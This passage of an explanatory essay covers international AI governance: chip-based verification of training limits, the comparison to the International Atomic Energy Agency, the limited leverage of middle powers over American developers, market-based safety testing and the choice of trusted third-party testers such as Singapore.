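Støre has compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons (News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026)). They can do this because uranium and plutonium are hard to make and can be counted. Anyone can copy a model's weights in minutes, but the many advanced chips needed to train a frontier model are much easier to count.

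Researchers have worked out roughly how chip-based verification could work. Each side would declare its large data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, then check what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run to check whether the record was genuine and matched the fingerprints.

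Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all the misused chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But this works only for declared sites, because smuggled chips held elsewhere would never be in the sample.

The smaller economies in the chip supply chain could help most by making undeclared chips easier to detect. TSMC knows how many advanced chips it has made, the Korean memory makers know how much high-bandwidth memory they have shipped, and ASML knows where its machines are. Inspectors could use the companies' combined records to estimate how many chips exist and compare that estimate with the number each side has declared. The companies keep these records for their own business and for export controls, and no international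 body collects them.

Norway and Britain have some relevant experience. From 2007 they studied how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. Their researchers developed a detector that showed only a green or red light, depending on whether the object had the expected properties. An AI inspector has a similar problem, because developers will not let a foreigner read their code or copy their weights. The two countries' new agreement on AI covers testing and international governance but not verification (Cabinet Office).

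Rival governments have not yet tried to verify an AI agreement because they have none to verify. Verification would become harder if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips, or if the danger came mainly from how people run existing models.

### The case that outsiders cannot bind the leaders

Leicht doubts that middle powers can constrain frontier developers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU's AI Act has faltered, and international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI as a strategic necessity. Technology rules also spread abroad more easily when they attracted little attention. He thinks middle powers should focus on how people use AI within their own borders.

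Events in 2026 support much of this. Washington refused Britain an exemption from its June order on Anthropic's models, and in September it asked developers to delay AISI's access to new models. The nuclear comparison is also less encouraging than it appears. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. Middle powers are asking for nearly the reverse, an institution in which countries with little to inspect would oversee the United States and China.

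Chatham House researchers cited in the same study think meaningful global coordination will be possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where existing institutions can take it on. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a treaty would take years while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). His advice is useful to the EU, which has such laws and a large market, but less useful to Kenya or Norway, whose courts have little power over a company in San Francisco.

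### Leverage through markets, chips and trusted testing

No middle power can order the American government to do anything, but each can decide what companies may sell on its territory, which can give it leverage over AI developers. Suppose a market provides 15% of a developer's revenue and requires a two-week safety test before release (invented figures). Delaying the model everywhere would cost the developer at most two weeks' revenue, or about 4% of a year's. The loss would probably be smaller, because customers would keep paying for the older model. Leaving the market would cost 15%, so the developer has good reason to comply.

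A country that provides 1% of revenue is in a weaker position, because the developer would sooner release the model elsewhere and make that country wait. Twenty such countries would together provide 20% of revenue, but they could act as one large market only if a single test satisfied all of them, since twenty separate tests in a row would take 40 weeks. Common standards and joint exercises would make that possible. Burnham's plan for a "coalition of the willing" on regulation could head in this direction. He has promised to outline it at the G20 meeting in Florida in December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

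Market leverage is limited because a developer willing to submit to a foreign test may be unable to if its own government forbids it, as the events of September showed. It also doesn't affect models that developers never sell, which may be the most dangerous kind.

Chip suppliers have more power over governments but would find it hard to use. The Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could in principle sell only to buyers who accept inspections. However, the United States already controls many of these sales, and Taiwan depends on the United States for protection. A refusal to sell would also work slowly, because installed chips keep running. These countries are more likely to contribute by keeping records for an agreement that the United States and China want than by forcing one on them.

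American and Chinese officials would not readily admit each other's inspectors to their laboratories, so a trusted third party could be valuable for testing if they ever agreed on limits. Britain has the most experience, but Beijing might see it as too close to Washington, so Singapore may be better placed. It is a founding member of both the network of AI safety institutes and Pax Silica, has led two of the joint testing exercises, and has said it is considering joining China's AI cooperation organisation. If American officials insist that partners choose one side, they may lose an inspector whom both sides could accept.
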